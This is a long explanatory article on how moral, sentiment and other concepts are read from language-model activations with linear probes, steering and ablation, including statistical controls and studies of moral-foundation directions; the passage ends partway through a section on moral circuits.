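# Low-dimensional representations of morality, harm and refusal in language models

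## How a concept can be read from a model's activations

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have found that they can use simple arithmetic on those lists to learn a good deal about the sentence, such as whether its tone is warm or hostile, whether the act it describes is wrong, or whether the request it contains is harmful. Often a single direction in the space of those numbers holds most of the information about such a property.

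The finding bears on an old dispute over whether advanced AI would learn what people value or only a flawed stand-in. If moral concepts take a simple form inside models, perhaps values are easy to learn. Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that values are computationally simple and that models learn them mostly as a by-product of training on text. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* holds that training's bias towards simplicity does more to preserve a model's competence in new situations than its good behaviour. How far the simple directions support either view depends on what the arithmetic can establish.

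### Tokens, layers and activations

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer combines information from that token and the ones before it, then adds the result to the token's vector. The vector at one token after one layer is called the activation, written h. In Meta's 2023 model LLaMA-2 7B, h has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, the model scores how closely h matches a stored output vector for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

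Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the activation at the last token can reflect the whole text, and many researchers take their readings there. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) does this for 14 models, including both base and post-trained models. A base model has been trained only to predict text, and a post-trained model is the same network after further training to act as an assistant. The comparison is useful because a moral direction in a base model can only have come from predicting text.

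### The formulas

The cheapest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Collect examples with the concept and examples without it, run them all through the model, and subtract one average activation from the other:

d = (average h with the concept) − (average h without it)

Dividing d by its length ‖d‖ gives the direction, a unit vector v. The dot product h · v, which is the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far the activation h extends along v.

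A linear probe has the same shape but takes its weights from a fitting procedure, usually logistic regression:

score = w · h + b

The procedure adjusts the weights w and the offset b so that, as far as possible, training examples with the concept get positive scores and examples without it get negative scores.

To compare two directions u and v, researchers use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

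It equals 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

All of this only reads the model. Two further operations change the activation in mid-computation and let the remaining layers run on the altered version. Steering adds a multiple of the direction, and ablation takes out whatever component the activation has along it:

steering: h′ = h + αv

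ablation: h′ = h − (h · v)v

The number α sets the strength of the push. In the experiments in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the effect was roughly proportional to α between −1 and 1 and tapered off outside that range.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose a toy model's activations each have only three numbers, and four short sentences produce the invented values below. The two positive sentences average (3, 0, 3), and the two negative ones average (−1, 0, 0). The difference is d = (4, 0, 3), which has length 5, so v = (0.8, 0, 0.6). The midpoint of the two averages has h · v = 1.7, so b = −1.7 is a natural offset.

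| Sentence | h | h · v | Score (h · v − 1.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was wonderful. | (3, 2, 2) | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| The soup was delicious. | (3, −2, 4) | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| The film was dreadful. | (−1, 2, 1) | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| The soup was disgusting. | (−1, −2, −1) | −1.4 | −3.1 |

The sentence "The concert was superb", which was not used to find the direction, has h = (2, 1, 4). Its score is 1.6 + 2.4 − 1.7 = 2.3, so the probe correctly classifies it as positive. Ablation subtracts 4v and leaves (−1.2, 1, 1.6), which has a component of zero along v and a score of −1.7.

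Every sentence scores −1.7 after ablation, including the one about the dreadful film, so the score no longer distinguishes between sentences, and a negative score doesn't mean that a sentence has become gloomy. The score is negative because the neutral point along v in this toy model is 1.7, not zero. For this reason, some experimenters set the component to its average over a dataset instead of to zero.

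Steering works in the same space. Adding 5v to the activation for the dreadful film gives (3, 2, 4), with a score of 3.1, and does not change the middle number. In this toy model the middle number tracks the topic, film or soup, and it dropped out of d because each topic appeared once among the positive examples and once among the negative ones. Without that balance, d can mix sentiment with topic. For example, computing it from only the wonderful film and the disgusting soup gives (4, 4, 3). If the cut-off is again halfway between the two examples, the dreadful film falls on the positive side.

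### The same procedure on real models

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small base models. They filled a film review template with positive or negative adjectives and derived a sentiment direction by five methods. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the difference of means and the weights of a logistic probe had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The least similar pair of methods had a similarity of 0.73, while random directions had similarities near zero. A direction derived from 30 positive and 30 negative English adjectives also gave interpretable results on the opening of *Harry Potter* in French.

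In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they then replaced an activation's component along the direction with the component from a review of opposite sentiment. Using the difference of means as the direction, this reversed the model's classification in 82% of the template reviews but in only 17% of real one-sentence reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A direction optimised on the same template data for its effect on the output reversed the classification in 54% of the real reviews. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy at classifying Treebank reviews, and nearly half of that loss came from ablation at commas alone, where the model apparently collects the sentiment of the preceding clause. So the model does use something close to this direction, but a swap along a single direction in one layer often fails to change the answer on ordinary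 text.

### Reading a concept and showing that the model uses it

A successful probe is evidence that the activations contain the information, though this evidence can be weak, as the next section explains. It does not show that later layers use the information. Testing that requires changing the activations and observing whether the output changes.

The distinction was already central to *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which gave a whole approach its name. Much earlier work had tried to trace individual neurons and the circuits that connect them. Zou and colleagues instead started from a high-level concept and looked for how the activation as a whole represents it. Their standard method has the model read a text inside a prompt of the form "Consider the amount of [concept] in the following", and records the activation at the last token. It then takes differences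 between pairs of activations and uses principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences vary most. This needs no labels and typically between 5 and 128 examples. By changing the concept and the texts, they applied the same general method to utility (which of two situations is better for the person in it), morality, harmlessness and much else.

Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers gave the model the utility scenarios without the question about the concept. The activations they read therefore partly reflected the model's response to being asked.

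To find a direction for utility, the researchers compared several methods on a post-trained LLaMA-2 model with 13 billion parameters. Logistic regression gave the most accurate probe, but pushing activations along its direction had little or no effect on the model's behaviour. Another method yielded a direction that both predicted and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, so the model evidently had other ways to get the answer. The difference of means did best across all three tests. The steering test scored the model's continuations with a sentiment classifier, so it measured how cheerful the text became, which is related to utility but not the same thing.

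The results on morality were more modest. Zou and colleagues trained small add-on weight matrices to shift models' activations away from immorality and power-seeking, then had the models play text adventures from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model, with game reward almost unchanged, and from 96.6 to 92.4 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Their immorality detector also responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless passages, which suggests that it responded partly to the words' associations and not only to something like intent.

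### The linear representation hypothesis

All these methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent high-level concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three ideas that researchers had been using the phrase for. In the subspace sense, the vector from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman", and the same holds for every such pair. In the measurement sense, a linear probe can read the concept. In the intervention sense, adding a vector changes the concept without changing unrelated concepts.

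They proved that the three are connected, at least at the last layer. If all pairs of output vectors differ along a common direction g, then the log-odds that the model continues with "queen" rather than "king" are proportional to h · g, so h · g is a linear probe. A similar condition on the activations of matched contexts ("He is the monarch", "She is the monarch") yields a steering vector. In LLaMA-2 7B they tested 27 concepts, most of them grammatical or lexical, and found a common direction for all but one, the relation of a thing to its part. Steering along the male-to-female direction after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. A direction from word pairs is also less likely than a fitted probe to pick up correlated concepts. If the French text used to fit a probe were mostly about men, the probe could partly detect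 maleness, much as the badly chosen sentences above mixed film with praise.

Park and colleagues also pointed out a problem with cosine similarity. One can transform a model's last-layer activations and its output vectors together so that every prediction stays the same but the angles between concept directions change, so training doesn't determine which angles are right. They proposed a modified dot product, uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance matrix of the model's output vectors. They chose it to make the directions of concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and language, perpendicular, and in their tests most of these directions were nearly perpendicular. That evidence now looks somewhat weaker, because even random vectors are nearly perpendicular in a space of thousands of dimensions, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*.

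Yao, Li and Liu (2026) also conclude, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, that the weights of a probe and a steering vector are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. We can see the difference in the toy model if we multiply the first number of every activation by ten and divide the model weights that read it by ten, which leaves the output unchanged. The difference of means goes from (4, 0, 3) to (40, 0, 3), while the probe weights that give the same scores as before go from (0.8, 0, 0.6) to (0.08, 0, 0.6). Their cosine similarity drops from 1 to about 0.2. A low cosine similarity between a probe and a steering vector is therefore poor evidence on its own that they concern different concepts.

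Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version is false. Some models, for example, represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers specify the model, layer, concept and dataset before making a claim, and say whether they are claiming that a linear readout exists or that the model uses it. They also note that the proofs cover the last layer, whereas experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Results about "king" and "queen" at the output therefore give little direct support to claims about harm or fairness in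 the middle layers, and those claims need their own experiments.

### Three meanings of "low-dimensional"

Calling a model's representation of morality low-dimensional may mean that it occupies few directions, that a probe for it has few parameters, or that it takes few bits to specify. A representation can be low-dimensional in one of these senses but not in another.

*Few directions* means the concept varies within a small subspace of the activations. Out of hundreds or thousands of directions, sentiment varies along roughly one, and the weekday circle spans two.

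*Few parameters* describes the device used to read the concept. A linear probe on LLaMA-2 7B has 4,097 parameters, one weight for each entry of h plus the offset, while the model has about 7 billion. The number of parameters need not match the number of directions the device depends on. For example, a rule that computes the length of h has no fitted parameters but depends on every dimension.

*Few bits* refers to description length, the number of bits needed to specify something completely. A single direction can have a long description. At 16 bits per entry, an arbitrary vector of 4,096 numbers takes 65,536 bits, though rounding or compression may reduce this considerably. A vector whose entries are all equal can be described in one short sentence. These figures assume the model is already available, because the vector picks out a concept only in combination with the network that computes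 h. Specifying the same concept from scratch would also require describing whatever part of the 7 billion weights turns a sentence into its activation.

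## What a high probe score proves when most concepts can be read linearly

A linear probe that picks out moral sentences with 96% accuracy does not by itself show that a model represents morality in a special way. Linear probes do about as well on many properties that have nothing to do with morality, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit a small dataset whatever its labels mean.

### Moral and non-moral concepts under the same procedure

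*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used the same procedure to train probes for several properties of text. The probes were trained on activations from an early training checkpoint of OLMo-2 1B, an open base model with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each activation. Each dataset consisted of sentence pairs that differ in one word or in word order. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over all the tokens of a sentence and trained a probe at every layer to tell the two kinds of sentence apart. The table gives the probes' average accuracy across layers on held-out sentences, next to the score of a classifier that uses only which words a sentence contains.

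| Property | Example of a pair | Linear probe | Words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral or neutral | She betrayed the woman / She greeted the woman | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | excellent food / terrible food | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Syntax | handed the finished report / handed finished the report | 0.774 | 0.59 |

Sentiment is slightly easier to read than moral content. Syntax is harder, perhaps because averaging over tokens discards much of the information about word order.

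A companion paper, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), trained separate probes on the finished model for six kinds of moral concern, including care, fairness and loyalty. It trained six more in the same way for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. All twelve reached 100% accuracy at their best layer, so on this evidence moral concepts are no easier to read from the model than the other six.

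Older and quite different models give similar results. In Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), a linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, identified words' parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, choosing from 45 tags. Linear methods can also target structure that spans many tokens. The probes in *H-Probes* (2026) estimate a node's depth in a tree and, from a five-dimensional projection, the distance between two nodes.

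### How many labellings a probe can fit

A linear probe separates its two classes with a flat boundary where its score is zero. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the ways a set of points can be labelled so that such a boundary separates the two classes.

Let N be the number of points and d the number of adjustable values in the probe, counting the offset. There are 2ᴺ ways to give each point a positive or negative label. Cover's count requires the points to be in general position, which Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, defines as every small enough subset being linearly independent. Here that means any d or fewer of the activations, once each has an extra entry of 1 to go with the offset. The number of labellings that a flat boundary can fit is then

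C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)]

where (n choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things from n.

The proof adds one point at a time. Any labelling that a boundary already fits will extend to the new point with at least one of the two labels. It extends with both labels exactly when some boundary that fits the old points can pass through the new one, because a slight tilt then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a point uses up one adjustable value, so there are C(N, d−1) labellings of this kind, and

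C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)

For the four corners of a square, d is 3 (two weights and an offset) and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. No straight line can fit the other two, which put each pair of opposite corners in its own class.

When N is no larger than d, the sum includes every possible term and C(N, d) equals 2ᴺ, so the probe can fit every labelling. At N = 2d it can fit exactly half of them, which is why Cover put the capacity of a linear classifier at two random patterns per weight.

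Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six moral concerns, using 64 sentences per probe. Each probe has 2,048 weights and an offset. If the sentences' activations are in general position, a probe of this size can fit all 2⁶⁴ possible labellings of them, including random ones, so its accuracy on the training set is no evidence that the model represents the concern. Even with 4,098 training sentences, it could fit half of all possible labellings without an error.

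Cover also defined a new point as ambiguous if different boundaries that fit the training labels can put it in different classes. With 64 training points and 2,049 adjustable values, every new point in general position is ambiguous, so the training labels alone don't determine whether a new sentence is classified as moral.

Probes still do well on new sentences, which doesn't contradict the theorem because Cover was counting arbitrary labellings. He explicitly set aside that real examples tend to cluster by category and that training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes. Success on held-out sentences is evidence of such clustering, so only held-out accuracy counts as evidence here.

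### How much sixteen correct answers establish

Each moral probe had 16 test sentences. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, the exact 95% confidence interval for 16 correct out of 16 reaches down to about 0.79. A probe whose true accuracy was 0.79 would still get all 16 right about one time in forty.

There are two reasons for even more caution. The 16 sentences form eight matched pairs, and if the probe tends to get both sentences in a pair right or both wrong, the evidence is closer to eight independent trials, for which the lower limit is 0.63. The reported score is also the best of 16 layers. If layers were independent, a probe with a true accuracy of 0.9 at every layer would score 16 out of 16 on at least one of them about 96% of the time. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller, and choosing the best layer did not raise the authority probe's score,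 which was perfect at all 16. Raising the lower limit to 0.95 would take 72 independent trials without a mistake.

### Control tasks

A bigger test set doesn't help if the probe has found a shortcut that works on both the training and test sentences. The most obvious shortcut is to identify individual words and memorise a label for each. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how far a probe can get this way. They assigned every distinct word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept the assignment wherever the word appeared. They then trained the same kind of probe on these meaningless tags and defined

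selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on real tags, but the network could have got most of its score by memorising tags. The control therefore guards against concluding that a property is present in the activations when the probe may have memorised it. The results also give some support to the preference for linear probes in research on moral directions, although the 71.2% score on random tags shows that a linear probe can memorise a lot too.

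*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks look little like natural language and that the best model for one is a pure memoriser. In a control task a word always has the same tag, whereas a real word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe got 74.48% on random tags. Ranked by selectivity, it would have been the worst method tested, but the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the information needed for a random task. If word identity is easy to read from the activations, a high control score is partly due to them and not only to the probe.

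*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to test for a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers transplant it into another computation. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, was higher by an average of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

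This second design suits moral sentences better than assigning a random label to each whole sentence. No probe can predict a coin toss for a sentence it has never seen, so that control would always score about 50%, and selectivity would be accuracy minus 50 percentage points. The control is informative only if each random label belongs to something that recurs across sentences, such as a verb or a topic, and the dataset has many sentences for each one.

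### Description-length probing

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, scored probes by the number of bits needed to send the labels, instead of by accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of sentences, but only Alice has the labels. If moral and neutral sentences are equally common, sending 64 labels without using the activations takes 64 bits. Alice can use fewer bits by sending a few labels first. Both train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat. If the probe gives the correct label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits.

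If a probe trained on the first 8 labels gave probability 0.9 to each of the other 56 correct labels, Alice would need 8 + 56 × 0.152, or about 16.5 bits, to send all 64. Random labels would still take at least 64 bits on average. The probe could fit them perfectly, as Cover's theorem guarantees, but only after Alice had sent them, so the fit would not save any bits.

Description length and accuracy differed most at ELMo's embedding layer, which gives a word the same vector in every context. A probe with two hidden layers scored 96.3% on Hewitt and Liang's random tags and 93.7% on the real ones, so judged by accuracy, the activations seem to contain the random tags better than grammar. A second version of the description-length method, which counts the bits needed for the probe's own weights, gave 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. At the next layer, the figures were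 470 and 85. Across ten probe settings at the embedding layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while description length ranked them correctly every time.

Description length therefore helps distinguish simple structure already present in the activations from a rule that needs many examples or a large probe. But like the bit counts for a single direction, it doesn't include the network that produced the activations.

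### Untrained networks and word counts

Even an untrained network maps text to points in a high-dimensional space. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through untrained layers, and a linear probe still identified the right part of speech 96.3% of the time. The two trained layers gave 97.2% and 96.6%. Their high scores therefore don't show that the trained layers added this knowledge, since the word vectors could already supply it. Selectivity did distinguish the trained layers, at 26.0 and 31.4 points, from the untrained ones, at 20.6.

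Description length doesn't always distinguish trained layers from random ones either. Voita and Titov found that trained layers usually gave shorter codes than random layers across seven linguistic tasks. The exception was coreference, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At ELMo's second layer, the random network had the shorter code under one way of computing the length (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), but the trained network had the shorter code under the other (55 against 65).

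The moral probe passes an easier version of this test. Reblitz-Richardson measured its accuracy on OLMo-2 1B as 0.586 before any training and 0.953 after 36,000 steps, so training clearly matters. But the word vectors also started out random, so the comparison can't show whether the later layers add anything to the learned meanings of single words.

A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a sentence but not their order, gets closer to answering that question. It scored 0.86 on the moral pairs, so vocabulary alone could provide most of the probe's performance. For example, "betrayed" usually appears in the moral sentence and "greeted" in the neutral one. Comparing the probe with this baseline keeps us from mistaking recognition of loaded words for an understanding of what happened. The probe beat word counts by 0.10, compared with about 0.18 for both sentiment and syntax, though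 the moral probe also had less room to improve. Reblitz-Richardson described a further check in which no loaded word appears in both the training and test sets, but did not run it. He relied instead on a harder set of moral sentences, where the probe also beat word counts on types of sentence absent from its training.

### Matched concepts and causal tests

The six non-moral concepts can also be read linearly, so high probe accuracy does not show that morality is special. A claim that it is special needs other evidence, such as the finding that the moral directions resemble one another more than the non-moral ones do (an average cosine similarity of 0.26 against 0.013). But this similarity could reflect emotion rather than morality, because betrayal and cruelty are upsetting as well as wrong, and the non-moral set included only one emotional concept, sentiment. Reblitz-Richardson identifies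 a matched set of emotional but non-moral concepts as the missing control. A sentence about a painful illness, for example, would test whether a probe responds to wrongdoing or to anything bad happening.

None of these controls shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Steering and ablation can, but they need controls too, because a large enough change to an activation will disturb almost any behaviour. In *H-Probes*, keeping more components of the activations, up to 50, made the probe fit better but made ablation less targeted. A fair test would ablate a moral direction, a random direction and a direction for a non-moral concept such as tense, all at the same strength, and compare the effects. Reblitz-Richardson reports an exploratory causal analysis of moral content in a larger OLMo model but rightly does not treat it as evidence. The analysis had no such control, and its peak layer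 changed with the probe's random seed.

### The standard for a moral probe

To support the claim that a model's activations contain moral information beyond vocabulary, a probe should be tested on at least a hundred or so independent pairs, with the layer chosen beforehand on other data. Words that give away the label in the test sentences should not appear in the training data. The probe should also score higher than both a bag-of-words classifier and a network with trained word vectors but random layers.

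Showing that a probe has found morality in particular takes more evidence than a high score. The same probe should separate wrongs from equally unpleasant misfortunes, and it should detect a wrong described in mild language. If the claim is that the model relies on the probe's direction, changing activations along that direction should alter the model's moral judgements more than an equal change along a random or non-moral direction, while leaving its grammar and factual answers mostly intact.

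## How moral content is arranged inside language models

A model's activations could encode moral information in several ways. The model might place theft, betrayal and grave desecration on a single scale from good to bad, or represent each along its own direction. Or it might evaluate them with the same mechanism it uses for bad manners and sloppy reasoning, and separately represent that they are moral matters.

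According to Yu and colleagues, early work by Schramowski and colleagues (2022) showed that language models organise moral judgments in ways that fit people's sense of right and wrong. Three studies from 2026 examine this arrangement more closely and reach different conclusions.

### Moral foundations

Two of the three studies categorize morality using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty, which was added later. The theory predicts that these concerns divide into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that bind groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). According to a rival theory, the Theory of Dyadic Morality, nearly all moral judgments are based on perceived harm.

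Yu and colleagues built a vector for each of the first five foundations. They started from published vignettes, which are one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a girl laughing at a classmate who forgets her lines in a play. They used GPT-5 mini to expand each category to about 200 vignettes, which human experts then reviewed. Another category, social norms, describes breaches of convention that are not moral wrongs. Each foundation's vector is the difference of means between its vignettes and the social-norm vignettes.

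The sentences on both sides of that subtraction describe someone breaking a norm, and they have the same form and similar lengths. The subtraction should therefore remove what the model represents about norm-breaking in general and leave what distinguishes, for example, cruelty from oddness.

The control doesn't remove differences in emotion, since cruelty is also more upsetting than oddness. To check for this, the researchers ran the vignettes through VADER, a word-based sentiment scorer, and found no uniform negative shift. Loyalty vignettes averaged +0.21, authority −0.19 and social norms +0.01. But the loyalty vignettes describe disloyal acts, so their positive score mainly shows that VADER doesn't measure how bad the described acts are.

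Yu and colleagues then tested the vectors on ordinary writing, using Reddit posts that human annotators had confidently assigned to a single foundation. They computed h · v for each post and compared the scores with those of non-moral posts. In all seven base models, every foundation's posts scored higher on average at the best layer, so this separation cannot come from post-training. Post-training strengthened the separation in some model families and weakened it in others.

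The separation is real but weak. The median AUROC across the base models was 0.61 for authority, the best foundation, and 0.56 for loyalty, the worst. An AUROC of 0.56 means that a random post about loyalty outscored a random non-moral post 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. These figures somewhat overstate the separation, because the researchers chose the best layer using the same posts and considered only layers where the vector pointed the right way. In the base version of Llama-3.1 8B, the vector pointed the wrong way at a third of the layers.

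### Distances between the foundations

Yu and colleagues used the same posts to measure the distance between each pair of foundations, in units of the spread within each foundation's posts. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models, with distances between 0.06 and 0.27. Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 models. In the post-trained Llama-3.1 8B, for example, the distance from authority was 0.82 for sanctity but only 0.07 for loyalty. Fairness was closer to authority than to care, also in 12 models.

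The moral concerns form roughly three groups: care, sanctity, and a cluster of fairness, loyalty and authority. The theory instead predicts a division into individual and group concerns. The researchers suggest that training that rewards compliance may have pulled fairness, loyalty and authority together.

They still conclude that models separate morality into "multiple, irreducible" dimensions, and that this supports the theory over harm-based accounts. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the finding that loyalty and authority nearly merge. The second doesn't follow, because posts about purity and posts about government differ in subject matter, so a model that graded every wrong by the harm it caused could still place them far apart.

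### What the foundation vectors contain and do

To find out what the vectors consist of, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each foundation, they selected the ten features per layer that were closest in direction to its vector. GPT-5.1 described the web texts that activated each feature most strongly, and five experts in the theory checked the descriptions.

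Some of the features in the post-trained Llama-3.1 8B are as expected, such as a care feature that responds to graphic accounts of suffering. But the authority features include one for mentions of assistants, as in "assistant professor", and one for polite, expert-style explanations, and a fairness feature responds to the grading of scientific evidence. These look more like subjects and styles that occur alongside authority and fairness in text than parts of a moral judgment.

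Steering gave stronger evidence. The researchers added each vector to the activation at the last token, scaling it to up to a fifth of the length of a typical activation, and had the model rate items from a moral questionnaire. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating on the matching part of the questionnaire rose roughly in proportion to the length of the added vector. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested.

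The vectors can change answers, but the reported slopes cover only the part of the questionnaire that matches the vector. A vector that made the model agree more with every item would produce the same slopes. A more demanding test used a vector running from authority to care and a separate questionnaire about personal values. The answers shifted in the predicted direction in 76% of cases. On a single question about political views, the answers shifted as predicted in only four of the 14 models, and in the base version of Mistral 7B every measured shift was in the opposite direction.

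### The angles between six moral directions

Reblitz-Richardson used six probes to cover the five moral foundations plus liberty. The average cosine similarity between their directions is 0.26, far below the 1 that a single all-purpose moral direction would give.

We can turn that average into a rough division between what the directions share and what is particular to each. If six unit vectors all have cosine similarity c with one another, the share of each one's squared length that lies along their average is

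(1 + 5c) / 6

With c = 0.26, the shared part makes up 38% of each direction, so about three fifths is specific to that direction. Six perpendicular vectors would give 17%, because each vector contributes to the average. The matched non-moral concepts, which have a similarity of 0.013, give 18%.

The similarity between directions depends heavily on the choice of neutral sentences. Each moral sentence in the experiment had its own matching neutral sentence. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared six non-moral concepts with one shared pool of 40 neutral sentences, the average similarity between their directions rose to 0.53, twice the moral figure. Subtracting the same neutral average from every concept made the directions similar regardless of the concepts.

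This undermines his attempt to replicate the shared moral component on published vignettes. He used five vignettes per foundation and a single neutral baseline, and found similarities of 0.42 to 0.62. He attributes the high values to the small sample, but his non-moral concepts were about as similar to each other when they shared a baseline, so the vignettes don't show that the common component is moral.

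He also reports that the six directions have an effective dimension of five at every layer, meaning that it takes five principal components to account for at least 90% of their variance. Five is the maximum, because the analysis first subtracts the average of the six vectors, which removes one dimension. Six random vectors also give five, so the figure only rules out a collapse into one direction, as he acknowledges.

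His test for the theory's two groups of foundations could not have reached statistical significance. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the predicted grouping had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted grouping never ranked higher than fourth of the ten. Loyalty and authority were the closest pair at the layer he examined in most detail, as in Yu and colleagues' models. But care and sanctity shared a cluster at 10 of 16 layers, whereas Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from everything else.

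Reblitz-Richardson also had an algorithm sort the 7-billion-parameter model's activations for moral sentences into clusters without using labels, then compared the clusters with the foundations. The best layer scored 0.032 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. A probe trained on labels can find the foundations, but they are not the main way moral sentences differ from one another inside the model.

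These results all come from a single-author preprint on one laboratory's models, with only 16 test sentences per foundation. The directions also depend on the method. For the same foundation, the difference-of-means direction and the probe direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.7. At the first layer, the difference-of-means directions were more alike across foundations than the probe directions were (0.41 against 0.22). Both methods found distinct directions with something in common, but gave different figures for how similar they were.

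### Dilemmas

If foundations have directions, a dilemma between two of them might be a blend of both. In one of Reblitz-Richardson's examples, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 such scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, each with a matched neutral sentence. He trained a probe for every pair and measured how much of its direction lay in the plane spanned by the two foundation directions:

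S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane‖²

S is 1 if a dilemma's direction is a pure blend of the directions for its two foundations, and 0 if it is unrelated to either. At each pair's best layer, S averaged 0.118. Because all the moral directions have something in common, the fairest comparison is with planes spanned by two foundations that the dilemma did not involve, for which the average was 0.044. A random direction would score about 0.001. In the larger OLMo model, S averaged 0.090 for the foundations in the dilemma and 0.032 for the others. A dilemma's direction therefore partly reflects which foundations are in conflict, and the two contribute about equally, but nearly nine tenths of it lies outside their plane.

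Reblitz-Richardson takes this remainder as a sign that the model represents the tension itself before settling on an answer, but it could also have other causes. The dilemmas are short stories and the foundation sentences are plain statements, and he names this difference in style as a likely source of much of the remainder. Noise must contribute too, since each dilemma probe fitted 2,048 weights to 16 pairs of sentences, with four pairs left for testing. Probing stories written in the same style but without a conflict would help separate the effect of tension from that of the story format.

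### A circuit that serves every kind of norm

The two studies described so far locate moral text in activation space. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) looks for the parts of a model that produce a moral verdict and tests whether those parts also produce other verdicts.

A model may continue the prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" with "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes the answer could be responding to the moral content, to the need for a judgment by some norm, or to the word "morally". To separate these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens, with one phrase better than the other by a particular standard.

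| Standard | Shared wording | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | … a crying child at the playground | Comforting | Mocking |
| Prudence | … the tent before the first camping trip | Inspecting | Forgetting |
| Etiquette | … the host when you arrive at a party | Greeting | Avoiding |
| Taste | … the hedges in front of a historic mansion | Trimming | Hacking |
| Evidence | … a surprising statistic before citing it | Verifying | Trusting |
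| None | The harvest after a season of … | steady rain | severe drought |

Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 on which the annotators largely agreed. On a scale from 0 to 3, the annotators gave the moral pairs an average moral rating of 2.8 and the pairs about other norms an average of 0.2. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and analyses before running any model on the pairs.

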